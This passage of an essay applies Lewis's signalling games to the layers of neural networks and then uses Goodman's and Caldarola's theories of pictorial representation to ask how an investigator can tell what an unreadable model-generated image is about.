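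The signalling game fits the inside of a network fairly well. An earlier layer acts as the sender, a later layer acts as the receiver, and training adjusts both according to whether the final output was good. The choice of vehicle is also arbitrary. If we swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, the network does the same thing as before. SmartCredit has 128 neurons in each layer, so each middle layer has 128! (about 4 × 10²¹⁵) equivalent arrangements. Lucie's number could have appeared at any of 128 positions, and nobody agreed on which one it would be.

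The objection about the investigator's code is stronger for internal states, because the words used to describe them have to come from somewhere. A probe's labels come from the person who chose the training examples. A verbalizer and its reconstructor share a code that is a signalling system in Lewis's sense, and its connection to English comes mainly from the warm start. An investigator who claims that "bridge" in a description has its English meaning therefore has to test that separately.

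### Pictures with no recognisable subject

The objection may apply to pictures as well as words. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that a picture represents its subject by denoting it within a system of symbols, much as a word does. He rejected the common view that a picture represents a thing by looking like it. A sitter resembles her portrait but doesn't represent it, and a painting of a castle looks more like other paintings than like any castle, yet it represents a castle. Goodman held that a picture seems realistic when we are used to its system.

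One of Goodman's examples is a jagged black line that could belong to an electrocardiogram or to a drawing of Mount Fuji. Only the height of the line at each point matters in the electrocardiogram, while its thickness and colour also matter in the drawing. So two images might be the same symbol in one system and different symbols in another, and an investigator who clusters a model's images with CLIP has chosen a system without saying so. If Goodman is right, an unreadable image needs a system just as an unreadable string does.

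Caldarola, in *How Abstract Images Have Aboutness*, disagrees about ordinary pictures. She follows theories on which a picture depicts a scene partly by being a geometrical projection of it from some viewpoint, which isn't a matter of habit. She also argues that an image that depicts nothing can still be about something, in at least four ways:

| Source of aboutness | Example | What an unreadable image from a model would need |
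|---|---|---|
| Convention | A yield sign | Users who respond to it by a shared rule |
| Causal trace | Lucio Fontana's slashed canvases, which are traces of the gestures that cut them | A known causal path from the input to the image |
| Exemplification | Robert Ryman's white paintings, which draw attention to their own paint and brushstrokes | Something that makes the image refer to a property it has |
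| Expression | Gerhard Richter's grey monochromes, which express despair | Viewers who imagine a feeling guiding the making of the image |

We can't discover the first two by looking. The Hubble telescope's spectrograph turned a star's ultraviolet light into an image that contains traces of elements from the first stars in the universe, but only somebody who knew how the image was made could tell. Repeated trials and contrast inputs give us that kind of knowledge about a model's images. But being a trace is a weak form of aboutness, because a trace, like a natural sign, can't be wrong.

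A picture's title is sometimes evidence of what its maker wanted. Caldarola points out that Mondrian's *Oval Composition (Trees)* doesn't immediately look like trees, but the title helps us see it as an abstract picture of them. A prompt is a poor substitute for a title because it comes from the user, not from whatever made the image. An investigator who knows the prompt was "harbour" will also find it easier to see masts in a few vertical lines.

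Expression can also mislead. Images of particle collisions at CERN use a different bright colour for each kind of particle, and the tangle of glowing lines looks lively. The colour code is a convention that carries scientific information, but as far as Caldarola knows, the liveliness carries none. If a model responds to photographs of harbours with bright, swirling images, people may well agree that the images look cheerful, but their agreement would be a fact about how people respond to colour. Contrast inputs, such as the same harbour darkened or without its boats, could show whether the brightness is related to the photograph.
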